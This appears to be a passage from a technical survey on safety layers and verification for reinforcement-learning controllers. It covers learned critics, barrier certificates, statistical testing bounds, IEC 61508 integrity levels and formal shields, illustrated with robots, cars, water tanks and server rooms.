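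They also measured how much this matters in standard simulated tasks, using reward critics. They trained the critics on a million steps generated by the controller being evaluated, the most favourable kind of data. Minimising the Bellman error directly gave the lowest Bellman error, but the value estimates were less accurate on average than those from a method that used a delayed copy of the network. With data from another controller, direct minimisation gave a Bellman error near zero but large errors in value. Safety critics generally use the delayed copy, so they avoid the worst of these methods, but a lower loss still doesn't show which of two critics is more accurate. Where a simulator is available, a better check is to start it from many states, run the controller to the end of each episode and compare the failures with the critic's predictions.

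### How FAITH trains its layer

The critic in *FAITH*, the humanoid method of Zhang and colleagues, estimates the worst harm that will follow an action even if the robot then does its best to avoid it. The correct estimate therefore depends on the robot and its surroundings, not on the current controller. However, the data still change with the controller, and the critic's accuracy can change too.

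Training repeats four steps:

1. The controller proposes actions, the layer corrects them, and the software stores what happens.
2. In some episodes a backup network, which learns to choose the action with the lowest predicted harm, drives the robot for part of the time. The controller never trains on these steps.
3. The critic, the backup network and the layer train on the stored experience.
4. The controller trains on its own latest corrected episodes, for task reward alone, while the layer stays fixed.

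The store is large enough to keep old steps that were unsafe or close to it. Without them, the critic could lose its ability to detect danger as the controller's behaviour improves.

The label for the critic is

$$y = (1-\gamma_h)\,h(s) + \gamma_h \max\{h(s),\; Q_h(s',\mu(s'))\}$$

where $h(s)$ is the present harm, positive during a violation, $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor and $\mu(s')$ is the backup network's action. The same argument as before limits the error to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma_h)$ for a fixed backup network, because taking a maximum never enlarges the difference between two estimates. But the values to which this rule converges are not quite the true worst harm, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose $\gamma_h = 0.99$ and the harm stays at −1 for 20 steps before an unavoidable violation of 0.2. The converged value at the start is −0.182 + 0.164 = −0.018. It is negative,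 so a layer with no margin would approve the action even though its critic had converged perfectly.

The layer is a network that learns to minimise

$$\lVert a - a_{\text{proposed}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \max\{0,\; Q_h(s,a) + \delta\}$$

where $\delta$ is a margin and the weight $\lambda$ grows during training. Even when a safe action exists, the layer may stop short of it if $\lambda$ is too small. Suppose the predicted harm falls by $g$ for each unit of correction. The layer then moves an action by at most $\lambda g/2$, because any further correction costs more than it saves.

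### What joint training achieved

In the simplest test, a point moves along a line with an acceleration between −1 and 1 and must stay within 1 unit of the centre, although the reward is highest 2 units away. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the best safe controller has a return of −219.4. FAITH reached −220.6 with no violations from any recoverable start, and its learned boundary was close to the true one in the states it visited.

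In the second test, a simulated car earned reward for driving round a circle without leaving a permitted area. The table shows the results of both tests when the team changed one part of the method. Safety is the percentage of episodes without a violation.

| Version | Safety, point | Return, point | Safety, car | Return, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100 | −220.6 | 100 | 19.2 |
| Controller not trained through the layer | 97.5 | −230.5 | 98.4 | 9.0 |
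| No episodes driven by the backup network | 83.9 | −221.6 | 97.7 | 18.2 |
| New controller trained behind the finished layer | 99.98 | −221.1 | 100 | 18.5 |
| Layer replaced by a numerical search | 100 | −220.7 | 96.9 | 18.8 |
| A quarter of the maximum $\lambda$ | 0.01 | −208.2 | 95.3 | 19.0 |

Training the controller through the layer more than doubled the car's return. It also seemed to improve safety a little, but the difference was smaller than the spread between runs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a controller trained without the layer may fill the store with unsafe proposals, making a good layer harder to learn.

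Without the backup episodes, results varied widely across three runs with the same amount of training. On average, 83.9 per cent of episodes were safe, with a standard deviation of 27.9, which fits two runs with no violations and one in which only about 52 per cent of episodes were safe. The numerical search used the same critic as the learned layer, but sampled 1,025 random actions and chose the approved one nearest to the proposal. It did worse with the car, perhaps because the nearest approved action tends to lie on the critic's boundary, where a small error matters most.

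The perfect scores come from three training runs per task. With no violations in three runs, the true share of runs with violations could still be as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The team also tested the safest of three late checkpoints from each run, so the results don't show how much safety varied after learning had mostly settled.

The humanoid results are statistically stronger but show a less clear advantage for learning. In the walking task, FAITH had violations in 2 of 4,096 episodes. A hand-designed barrier that treated the robot as a simple moving point matched this at two cautious settings but earned 8 and 11 per cent less reward. At a looser setting it earned the same reward as FAITH and had 12 violations. In a harder test that began every episode with a push, FAITH kept 85.5 per cent of episodes safe and the best barrier kept 84.5 per cent safe, a difference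 within sampling error. The trials on a physical humanoid were demonstrations and produced no violation rate.

### The theorem for a perfect layer

FAITH includes a proof that training behind the safety layer does not reduce the achievable reward. The proof requires a perfect layer, and Zhang and colleagues write that it "is not a guarantee for the deployed controller". It applies a theorem from *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025).

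A perfect layer has two properties in every recoverable state. Every action it sends leads only to recoverable states, and it leaves a proposal alone if that proposal already does so. The theorem also assumes that every episode starts in a recoverable state, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the system nor the layer changes over time. It then establishes three things:

- No violation occurs at any point in training, whatever the controller proposes.
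- A learning algorithm that would converge on ordinary problems of this type also converges behind the layer.
- The best controller behind the layer earns as much as the best controller that never breaks a limit.

The third claim follows from the two properties. The layer leaves a safe controller's actions unchanged, so that controller earns the same return with the layer as without it. Since the layer sends only safe actions, no controller behind it can earn more than the best safe controller.

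A perfect layer ensures safety before the controller has learned anything, so convergence improves only performance. Training with such a layer keeps whatever convergence guarantee the learning algorithm already had, which is usually weak for neural-network controllers. Training the layer alongside the controller breaks the assumption that the layer stays the same, whether or not the layer makes errors. FAITH freezes the layer during each controller update, but this satisfies the assumption only until the next update.

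Oh and colleagues tested two safety layers on a simulated car. Both layers used the same kind of learned value estimate and backup controller, and the researchers trained both before the controller. The first layer approved an action if its learned value was acceptable. It allowed some violations, though fewer than two methods without a layer. The second layer simulated each proposed action followed by the backup controller's actions, and approved the proposal only if the car stopped safely. It had no violations in five runs on each of two tasks, and on one task it also gave a higher final return than the first layer. Avoiding all violations in this test required an accurate simulator during operation, which a learned value is meant to replace.

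### Interventions take the controller to new states

A correction changes where the system goes next. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a real robot arm. The controllers were vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They had learned by imitating people. An obstacle blocked the arm's usual path, and a barrier function computed from camera measurements kept the arm away from it.

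Without the layer, the arm hit the obstacle in all 20 runs of each test. The layer prevented every collision, but one model's success at closing a drawer fell from 45 to 5 per cent and the other's from 70 to 40. The layer had pushed the arm into positions that were rare in the demonstrations. With the same number of demonstrations but more varied paths, success with the layer rose to 75 and 70 per cent. But one model put a sponge in a basket slightly more often with the layer (40 per cent) than without it (35 per cent).

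The layer maintained safety despite this shift because it did not depend on the demonstrations. A learned layer depends on its training data, so if its corrections lead to states that are rare in that data, it must evaluate the next action where its critic is least reliable. Huang and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this, and it involved neither RL nor a learned layer.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a learned layer in a simulated game, where one four-legged robot tries to reach a line and another tries to stop it. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses. The team trained the layer first and froze it, then trained some controllers with it in place and added it to others only after those controllers had been trained. The table shows the percentage of games each type of controller won and the percentage it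 completed without committing a violation itself.

| How the controller trained | Won, no layer | Won, with layer | Safe, no layer | Safe, with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 68.1 | 46.0 | 69.7 | 69.1 |
| Fixed penalty | 51.4 | 41.6 | 68.9 | 76.6 |
| Adjustable penalty | 63.0 | 49.5 | 67.6 | 75.7 |
| Budget for violations | 22.3 | 30.6 | 46.9 | 71.4 |
| Behind the layer | – | 77.5 | – | 87.9 |

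Adding the layer late improved safety in three of four cases and reduced wins in three. Wu and colleagues attribute the weak play to the controllers' never having trained with the layer, so that they kept proposing actions it had to override. In a symmetric version of the game, adding the layer late raised safety by up to 22.4 percentage points and changed win rates by no more than 7.4 points.

The last column shows that the same frozen layer was much safer with some controllers than with others. A perfect layer would have scored 100 per cent in every row. The violation rate depends on both the layer and the controller, which is a reason not to quote a single rate for a learned layer. The controller that trained behind the layer had the fewest violations, which shows that joint operation helped.

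### When the controller finds the layer's mistakes

Training behind a layer can also make violations more frequent, because the controller maximises reward over every action the layer permits, including unsafe actions it permits by mistake. If one of these yields more reward than any safe action, the third claim of the perfect-layer theorem fails, and the controller with the highest reward behind the layer is unsafe.

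A safety layer with a low average error rate can still allow many violations. Suppose the layer wrongly approves one action in 1,000. A controller that proposes actions at random would take such an action on 0.1 per cent of steps. If that action is the most rewarding, a fully trained controller will take it whenever it is available. So the violation rate can rise as the controller converges, even if the layer's error rate on random actions stays the same.

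Continued training of the layer works against this. Each violation enters the data, the critic raises its risk estimate there, and the layer begins to block the action. The controller then moves to the next most rewarding option, which may be another unsafe action that the layer wrongly approves. This process could end with no such errors left that increase the controller's reward, but the proofs for a perfect layer do not imply that it will. Like the refitted energy constraints of Ceusters and colleagues, the critic corrects wrong approvals only after violations. Wrong rejections may last longer because the critic's data lack the blocked actions. The backup episodes in FAITH and the deliberately risky actions in the 2020 method help fill such gaps.

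None of these experiments directly measures whether a controller settles on a learned critic's mistake. The closest evidence comes from two deliberately weak layers in FAITH's point-on-a-line test. One used a quarter of the usual $\lambda$, and only 0.01 per cent of episodes were safe, with a return of −208.2. The other was a hand-designed barrier that did not account for the acceleration limit. Controllers trained with it were safe in 99.95 per cent of episodes at a cautious setting and in none at a loose one, where the return was −187.5. Both unsafe returns are above −219.4, the highest return a safe controller can achieve.

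This is the pattern the argument predicts, but the layers were deliberately made too weak, and the tests don't separate the effect of training behind them from the effect of their weakness. A controller could benefit from the limit on the correction. If the layer can move an action by at most 0.5 and the most rewarding action is 0.3, the controller can propose 0.8 and have it corrected to 0.3.

A return above the best known safe return is therefore a warning sign. For most plants this figure isn't known exactly, but an unexplained jump in reward late in training is still a reason to inspect the actions that produced it.

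### A proof that depends on the controller's training

Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024), in *POLICEd RL*, avoid the problem of a mistaken safety layer by not using a separate one. They train the controller itself to push the system away from a limit, and they state that the safety guarantee depends on training converging. Convergence here requires the controller to pass a test at a finite number of points, which is a more specific condition than a flat loss.

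The method places a buffer next to the limit. For a server room with a limit of 27°C, the buffer could run from 26 to 27°C and include every permitted value of the other state variables. Inside it, the network's structure forces the action to be an affine function of the state, which means a linear function plus a constant. The room's response also has to be roughly affine there. Let $\eta$ be the largest error, in degrees per minute, of some affine model of how fast the temperature changes. The test requires the temperature at every corner of the buffer to change at a rate of

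$$\dot T \le -2\eta$$

If the test holds, the affine model gives a rate of at most $-\eta$ at each corner. An affine function on such a region reaches its maximum at a corner, so the model's rate is at most $-\eta$ throughout the buffer. The true rate differs from the model's by at most $\eta$, so it is never positive there. The temperature therefore can't rise anywhere in the buffer, so it can't cross from the safe side to the limit.

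With $\eta = 0.1$, the room must cool by at least 0.2 degrees a minute at every corner. If training ends with one corner cooling by only 0.15, the model's rate of temperature change there could be as high as −0.05, and the true rate nearby could be +0.05. The controller may still be safe, but the proof doesn't apply, even if the reward levelled off long ago.

This needs far fewer checks than the coverage theorem for demonstrations. If the permitted ranges of the variables form a box, a state with six variables has 64 corners, compared with a million samples in the earlier example. The number still doubles with each added variable, so 80 variables would give about $10^{24}$ corners.

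The guarantee also covers only one linear limit on a system without randomness, and it requires the action to affect the rate of change of the limited quantity directly. A robot whose controller sets its velocity can satisfy this for a limit on position, but the braking car cannot, because its brakes change its speed and only later its distance from the wall. For a controller that acts at intervals, the buffer must also be wider than the largest movement towards the limit in one step. The guarantee also depends on an estimate of $\eta$. Overestimating it makes the test harder to pass, while underestimating it can invalidate the proof without any sign in the training results.

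Bouvier and colleagues report better constraint satisfaction and higher reward than competing methods in simulations of a seven-joint robot arm. Their guarantee applies only once the controller passes the test at every corner, so the controller can break the limit during training before then. Any later training changes the actions at the corners, so the engineer must rerun the test before relying on the proof.

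## Checking a trained layer: proof and statistical testing

Bouvier and colleagues could check a controller at a finite number of corners because they had forced it to be affine near the limit. An ordinary neural network has no such structure, so good behaviour at sampled states proves nothing about the states between them unless the samples are as dense as the coverage theorem requires. Engineers can check such a network in two ways. They can use a computer to prove that it meets the safety conditions over whole regions of states, which usually requires the plant's equations. Or they can run the finished system many times and calculate how high its failure rate could still be. Testing needs no equations, but the result holds only for conditions like those of the test.

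### Training until the loss proves safety

Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, train a barrier function on sets of states instead of single samples. Their plant follows known equations $\dot x = f(x)$, and the network $B$ must meet three conditions:

$$B(x) > 0 \quad \text{in every unsafe state}$$

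$$B(x) \le 0 \quad \text{in every initial state}$$

$$\nabla B(x) \cdot f(x) < 0 \quad \text{wherever } B(x) = 0$$

The signs are the reverse of those used for barrier functions earlier, so here a positive $B$ means unsafe. To get from an initial state to an unsafe one, the plant would have to cross the surface $B = 0$ while $B$ was rising, and the third condition rules that out.

The software describes a set of states as a zonotope, which is a centre plus fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. The states from 1 to 3, for example, become $2 + \beta$. Suppose one unit of the network computes $2x$, another computes $x$, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. The result is $(4 + 2\beta) - (2 + \beta) = 2 + \beta$, which correctly runs from 1 to 3. A program that recorded only each unit's range would subtract 1 to 3 from 2 to 6 and get −1 to 5, because it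 ignores that both units depend on the same $x$.

The software can calculate exactly how a linear layer transforms a zonotope, but it has to approximate nonlinear layers. For example, suppose a unit turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones alone, and its input $\beta$ is between −1 and 1. Its output always lies between the lines $0.5\beta$ and $0.5\beta + 0.5$, so the software can write it as $0.25 + 0.5\beta + 0.25\beta'$, where $\beta'$ is a new free number between −1 and 1. That expression runs from −0.5 to 1, while the true output runs from 0 to 1. The calculated set always contains every possible output, but it can also contain values the layer can't produce.

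The loss applies to the worst value in each calculated set:

$$\max(0,\ \epsilon - \underline{B}_U) + \max(0,\ \overline{B}_I) + \sum_i \max(0,\ \overline{D}_i + \epsilon)$$

Here $\underline{B}_U$ is the lowest value that $B$ might take in the unsafe states, and $\overline{B}_I$ is the highest it might take in the initial states. The software covers the surface $B = 0$ with small pieces, and $\overline{D}_i$ is the fastest that $B$ might be rising on piece $i$. $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. Training stops when the loss reaches zero, which proves that all three conditions hold in every state, because the sets leave no states out. The critic in the earlier example of a robot on a ramp also reached zero loss, but it was badly wrong about states missing from its log.

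A loss above zero may mean either that the network is wrong or that the calculated sets are too loose to show that it is right. The software tightens the sets by splitting the state space and discarding pieces where $B$ can't be zero.

### Thirteen systems, ten seeds each

Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested the method on 13 systems with two to nine state variables, using ten random seeds for each. All 130 runs ended with a valid certificate, and the average time per system ranged from 0.5 to 19 seconds on a laptop. The table compares six of the systems with FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training on samples and running a separate check.

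| System | Variables | Form of $B$ | Time | FOSSIL success | FOSSIL time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 | Two hidden layers of 5 units | 19.0 s | 100% | 0.1 s |
| Darboux | 2 | One hidden layer of 8 units | 5.2 s | 90% | 5.7 s |
| Lyapunov | 3 | One hidden layer of 8 units | 2.1 s | 100% | 0.5 s |
| Peruffo | 6 | Linear | 3.1 s | 70% | 12.2 s |
| Peruffo | 8 | Linear | 1.0 s | 80% | 47.7 s |
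| Ratschan | 9 | Linear | 1.1 s | 100% | 1.6 s |

The third column shows that the network was a single linear layer for every system with four or more variables, so $B$ was a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant and the safe region had a flat edge. Curved edges appeared only with two or three variables, which limits what the results show about large systems. A braking car, for example, needs a curved edge because its stopping distance grows with the square of its speed.

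The perfect success rate also depended on choosing a network and a splitting scheme for each system. A linear $B$ never worked for the Exponential system but always worked for the four-variable Peruffo system, where a network with two hidden layers succeeded in only 30 to 50 per cent of runs. A more flexible network can represent more safe regions, but it can also be harder to certify. The computing time for one training pass grows only polynomially with the number of variables, but there is no limit on how many passes or pieces a curved edge will need.

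The proof assumes that $f$ is exactly right and that no disturbance acts on the plant. The equations also have no separate variable for the control action, so for a plant under RL control, $f$ has to include the controller and any safety layer. Retraining the controller or losing 5 per cent of a pump's power changes $f$ and voids the certificate.

### Larger networks and any controller

In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) consider a plant that follows $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$ with limits on the action $u$. They prove that every state in the certified region has some permitted action that satisfies the barrier condition. A safety layer can then enforce the condition by projection, whatever action the controller proposes. The engineer can retrain the controller without repeating the proof, provided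 that $f$, $g$ and the action limits stay the same. As with other barrier functions, the guarantee assumes that the layer corrects the action continuously.

Given a trained network, the method divides the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents. On each triangle, it calculates linear lower and upper bounds on the network, its slopes and the equations of motion, then combines them into a linear lower bound on the barrier condition. A linear function on a triangle is lowest at a corner, so the corner values are enough to find the bound's minimum over the whole triangle. The check can prove the condition there, find a state that violates it, or be inconclusive. If it is inconclusive, the software splits the triangle across its longest edge and checks the pieces.

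Vertovec and colleagues certified all six of their test networks on an ordinary desktop computer. One with two layers of 64 units needed 1.66 seconds and 1,432 regions, while dReal, a general solver for nonlinear formulas, took 635 seconds on the same network. The largest network, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, took 145 seconds, and dReal timed out on it. But another network with two layers of 64 units needed 36 minutes and just over 3 million regions. The plant and the shape of the safe region affect the amount of computation more than the size of the network does. None of the plants had more than four variables.

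Networks built from ReLU units, a common type, are also harder to check because these units turn negative inputs into zero, which creates kinks where the slope is undefined. According to Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, some earlier checks assumed a value for the slope there, which is not rigorous. Their test uses the fact that such a network is linear on each of many pieces. It checks the direction of motion on every piece that the edge of the safe region passes through, and the certificate is valid if and only if all of them pass. A failure therefore proves that the certificate is wrong, though the plant may still be safe. The number of pieces can in principle double with each added unit, so 20 units could produce about a million.

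### Replacing the equations with a recording

Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, start from a short recording instead of a complete model. They assume that the plant moves in steps according to

$$x^+ = A\,\mathfrak{D}(x)$$

where $x^+$ is the next state, $\mathfrak{D}(x)$ is a known list of terms such as $x_1$, $e^{-x_1}$ and $\sin^2 x_1$, and $A$ holds the unknown coefficients. In their main example, the plant has two variables, the list has six terms and the recording is a single trajectory of length seven.

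That is enough because the recording determines $A$ exactly. For example, a plant with one variable and the rule $x^+ = ax + bx^2$ might move from 1 to 0.7 and then to 0.448. These steps give $a + b = 0.7$ and $0.7a + 0.49b = 0.448$, so $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.2$.

The trajectory has to vary enough to separate the terms. Formally, the matrix with one row per term and one column per recorded step must have full row rank, which requires at least as many steps as terms. A plant at rest gives the same equation at every step, so even a year of such data cannot separate $a$ from $b$. Operating logs have the same fault when a rule held the settings constant.

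The readings must also be free of noise. If the sensor reports 0.458 instead of 0.448, the coefficients come out as about 0.55 and 0.15. The predicted step from $x = 2$ then ends at 1.70 instead of 1.80, an error almost ten times as large as the reading error. The list must also contain every term that affects the plant. Extra terms do no harm, but a trajectory of length seven leaves almost no spare data for detecting a missing term when the list already has six. Wooding and colleagues point to methods for noisy data and for missing terms of bounded size, but their proofs do not use them.

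Their $k$-inductive certificate is also less strict than an ordinary barrier certificate, which must not rise at any step of a discrete-time plant. It can rise by up to $\epsilon$ in one step, as long as it is no higher after $k$ steps than before. To allow for these temporary rises, it must be above $(k-1)\epsilon$ in every unsafe state. With $k = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the successive values −0.02, 0.07 and −0.03 are acceptable. In the main example, a solver rejected the first trained network and returned a state that broke a condition. After retraining with 20 extra points near that state, the second network passed, though it would have failed the ordinary test.

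A safety layer trained without a model of the plant can still need one for its proof. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) train a safety layer by RL without using the plant's equations. Their certificate covers every action a controller could propose, but checking the certificate requires exact linear equations for the plant.

### What a clean test is worth

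When nobody has reliable equations, the remaining option is to test. Suppose that each episode fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of $N$ episodes without a failure is $(1-p)^N$. At 95 per cent confidence, a clean test rules out every $p$ for which that chance is below 5 per cent, which leaves

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Showing that $p$ is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean episodes. If an episode is a day of operation, that is 82 years. A single failure along the way raises the requirement to about 47,000 episodes. A simulator can run that many, but the result then applies to the simulator.

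A low failure rate per step can still mean frequent failures. If each of the 1,440 one-minute steps in a day has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure that day is $1 - 0.9999^{1440}$, or about 13 per cent, which is roughly one day a week.

Yin and colleagues' layer had no violations in 100 simulated episodes in each of its test settings. By the rule above, this result is compatible with violations in up to 3 per cent of episodes. When the task was balancing a pole on a cart, each episode had 300 steps, making 30,000 steps in total. Treating every step as a separate trial would give an upper bound of 1 violation per 10,000 steps from the same data.

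Treating neighbouring steps as independent trials would be a mistake. A server room at 24°C will be close to 24°C a minute later, and a faulty thermometer will still be faulty. If conditions change about once an hour, the 1,440 one-minute steps in a day amount to only about 24 separate tests. Thirty thousand steps cover only about 21 days, and three weeks without a failure in April do not show how the layer will perform in July.

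Dependence between steps can also make days with a violation rarer. If violations come in runs of ten steps, a rate of 1 in 10,000 steps means a violation on about 1.4 per cent of days instead of 13 per cent. But the same dependence can make a clean test record less convincing. Testers can avoid both effects by counting whole episodes with independently drawn starting conditions.

### How a valid test becomes void

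A test samples the states that one controller visits, so the layer may make errors more often when a new controller visits other states. This happened with the frozen layer in Wu and colleagues' robot game, and insulin forecasts became less accurate on unseen patients for a similar reason.

Adjusting the layer can have the same effect. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) describes a system that switches to a learned safe controller when a learned value falls below a threshold. The method first uses test data to set a more cautious threshold. This alters the point at which the safe controller takes over, and therefore which states the system reaches, so a second round of testing measures safety with the new threshold.

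Repeated attempts weaken the evidence too. A layer with a true failure rate of $3/N$ has a 5 per cent chance of completing $N$ test episodes without a failure. If a team tests 20 such layers and keeps whichever passes, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. The rule holds only if the team fixes the design before testing it on new episodes.

### Certifying a learned safe set by sampling

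The same arithmetic can certify a whole set of states. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, did this for three simulated cars that steer but move at constant speed. Each car has two position variables and a heading, so the state has nine variables. A neural network estimates how far beyond the collision distance the closest pair would stay if all three cars steered as well as possible. The states from which a collision is unavoidable form the backward reachable tube, and all other states form the safe set. Because the network makes errors, Lin and Bansal keep only the states where its estimate is above a threshold.

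They then draw $N$ states at random from this set, simulate the learned steering from each, and count the $k$ runs that end in a collision. The bound is a collision rate $\epsilon$ at which so few collisions would be very unlikely. If each run collides with probability $\epsilon$, independently of the others, then

$$\Pr(\text{at most } k \text{ collisions in } N \text{ runs}) \le \beta$$

With confidence of at least $1-\beta$, at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the set is unsafe. If $k = 0$ and $\beta = 0.05$, this bound reduces to the $3/N$ rule again.

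Lin and Bansal chose $\beta = 10^{-16}$, which makes an unlucky sample practically impossible. A clean test then needs about $37/\epsilon$ runs, only 12 times as many as at 95 per cent confidence, whereas each tenfold cut in $\epsilon$ takes ten times as many runs. With $\beta$ this small, the chance of a false certificate is at most $10^{-13}$ even after trying 1,000 thresholds on the same data.

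With no collisions allowed, the method certified a set with a volume of 0.56 as at least 99.999 per cent safe. The formula implies that this took about 3.7 million simulated runs. Allowing some collisions increased the certified volume to 0.81 and lowered the safety level to 99.974 per cent, which corresponds to roughly 700 collisions in the same number of runs. The larger set gives the cars much more freedom. Whether the lower safety level is acceptable depends on how serious a collision would be.

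This calculation comes from scenario optimisation, in which a designer finds the best solution that satisfies $N$ randomly drawn constraints and then bounds the chance that a new draw violates it. If the sample also determines the design, the designer needs more draws. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, use the rule

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + d\right)$$

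where $d$ is the number of quantities that the sample determines. For one quantity, a risk of 1 per cent and a confidence of 99.9 per cent, $N$ is 1,582. They applied the approach to a simulated drone race with 12 state variables. The learned controller flies only in the certified region, and a model-based controller takes over outside it.

Conformal prediction gets similar bounds by ranking errors. Suppose an engineer has 99 forecast errors from examples kept out of training. If the next error comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99, whatever the shape of the error distribution. The engineer can use that 95th smallest error as a margin. Lin and Bansal proved that this form of conformal prediction reduces to a scenario method.

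The ranking argument requires exchangeable data, meaning that any order of the examples is equally likely. Successive readings from a plant usually fail this condition. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses a version for time-dependent data that keeps adjusting the threshold as errors appear. Its guarantee covers only an average rate over time, so failures can still cluster. That rate counts only actions that the learned safety function classifies as unsafe, so it excludes dangerous actions that the function wrongly classifies as safe.

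*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) adds that a conformal set can contain the next sample with the promised probability and still be far from the full set of states the plant can reach. It may leave out rare states that matter most.

The sampling distribution causes a related problem for a safety layer. Lin and Bansal's percentage refers to states drawn from the whole safe set, but a layer that intervenes late acts mostly near the set's edge, where errors in the network matter most. If interventions happen in a slice that makes up 0.1 per cent of the set, and all the unsafe states allowed by a bound of 0.026 per cent lie in that slice, then 26 per cent of the slice is unsafe. An engineer using the set for such a layer should draw the test states from where the layer will intervene.

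### Failure rates in industrial safety

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets numerical targets at four safety integrity levels (SILs). The target is a probability of failure per demand for protection that has to act at most once a year, and a rate of dangerous failures per hour for protection that acts more often. The table gives the limits for the three lower levels, taken from *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a presentation by the 61508 Association, and from the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs. The last column applies the $3/N$ rule to the least strict hourly rate at each level.

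| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean operation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 3,400 years |

The hourly column applies to a layer that checks every action. A failure chance of 1 in 10,000 per one-minute step is 0.006 per hour, which is 600 times the SIL 1 limit. Zhan and colleagues' cooling controller ran for 2,000 hours without a failure, which rules out only rates above 0.0015 per hour, still 150 times the limit. One hundred identical plants could together collect the 34 years of failure-free operation needed for SIL 1 in about four months, if their conditions were independent and the controller stayed the same.

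Lin and Bansal's bound of 0.026 per cent falls within the SIL 3 range if each starting state counts as one demand. For that to hold in use, real demands would have to follow the test distribution and the simulator would have to be accurate. The 61508 Association's presentation, however, uses the SIL ranges to quantify random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks. A network's errors aren't random in this sense, because the same state produces the same wrong answer each time and a second copy would fail together with the first.

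Guidance on AI in such systems is still at an early stage. ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. The certification company Nemko notes that the report sets no mandatory requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, has the same title and is to have three parts. ISO/IEC registered *Part 1: Requirements* as a project in May 2024. The planned *Part 2: Guidance* covers the same two arrangements as TR 5469. *Part 3: Examples of application* was still a committee draft when voting on it closed in April 2026.

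The choice between the two arrangements changes what must be proved about a learned layer. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that the required probability of failure per demand depends on how often the protection has to act and how many accidents are tolerable. Suppose a conventional backup has to act once a year and the operator accepts one accident in 500 years. The backup may then fail on 1 demand in 500, which is SIL 2. The learned layer in front of it needs no SIL of its own, because it is there to keep those demands rare. The operator still has to keep counting them, because a deteriorating layer will trigger the backup more often than assumed.

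## Formal shields and model-based filters: assurance that does not wait for training

A formal shield can work from the first action, whereas a learned safety layer gives no protection until it has data. The shield doesn't need to learn what must never happen or how the plant can behave, because people describe both in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute a shield from these two descriptions before an RL controller starts learning, so the protection depends on how good the descriptions are.

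### A shield for a water tank

Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in an unknown way, so the controller has to learn which levels use less energy. Each second, it chooses whether the inlet valve is open or closed. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and 0 to 1 litre a second flows out whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

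Alshiekh and colleagues write these rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. $G$ means "at every moment" and $X$ means "one step later". The rule for a closing valve is

$$G\big((\text{open} \land X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \land XXX\,\text{close})\big)$$

If the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must also be closed two and three seconds from now. A shield of this kind can enforce only rules whose violation shows up within a finite time. It can enforce "never run dry" but not "fill up eventually", because the tank could always fill up later.

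The shield also needs an abstraction, a simplified model with a finite number of states. The abstraction has to include everything the plant might do, but it doesn't have to predict what the plant will actually do. For the tank, the ranges of the flows are enough. The model can omit the heater because it doesn't affect the water level.

Software then combines the rules and the abstraction into a game whose state records the water level and how long the valve has had its current setting. An opponent chooses any flows within their ranges, the system chooses the valve setting, and the system loses if it breaks a rule. The tank's game has 602 states, which is consistent with six valve conditions at each of 100 levels, plus one state for a broken rule and one for behaviour outside the abstraction.

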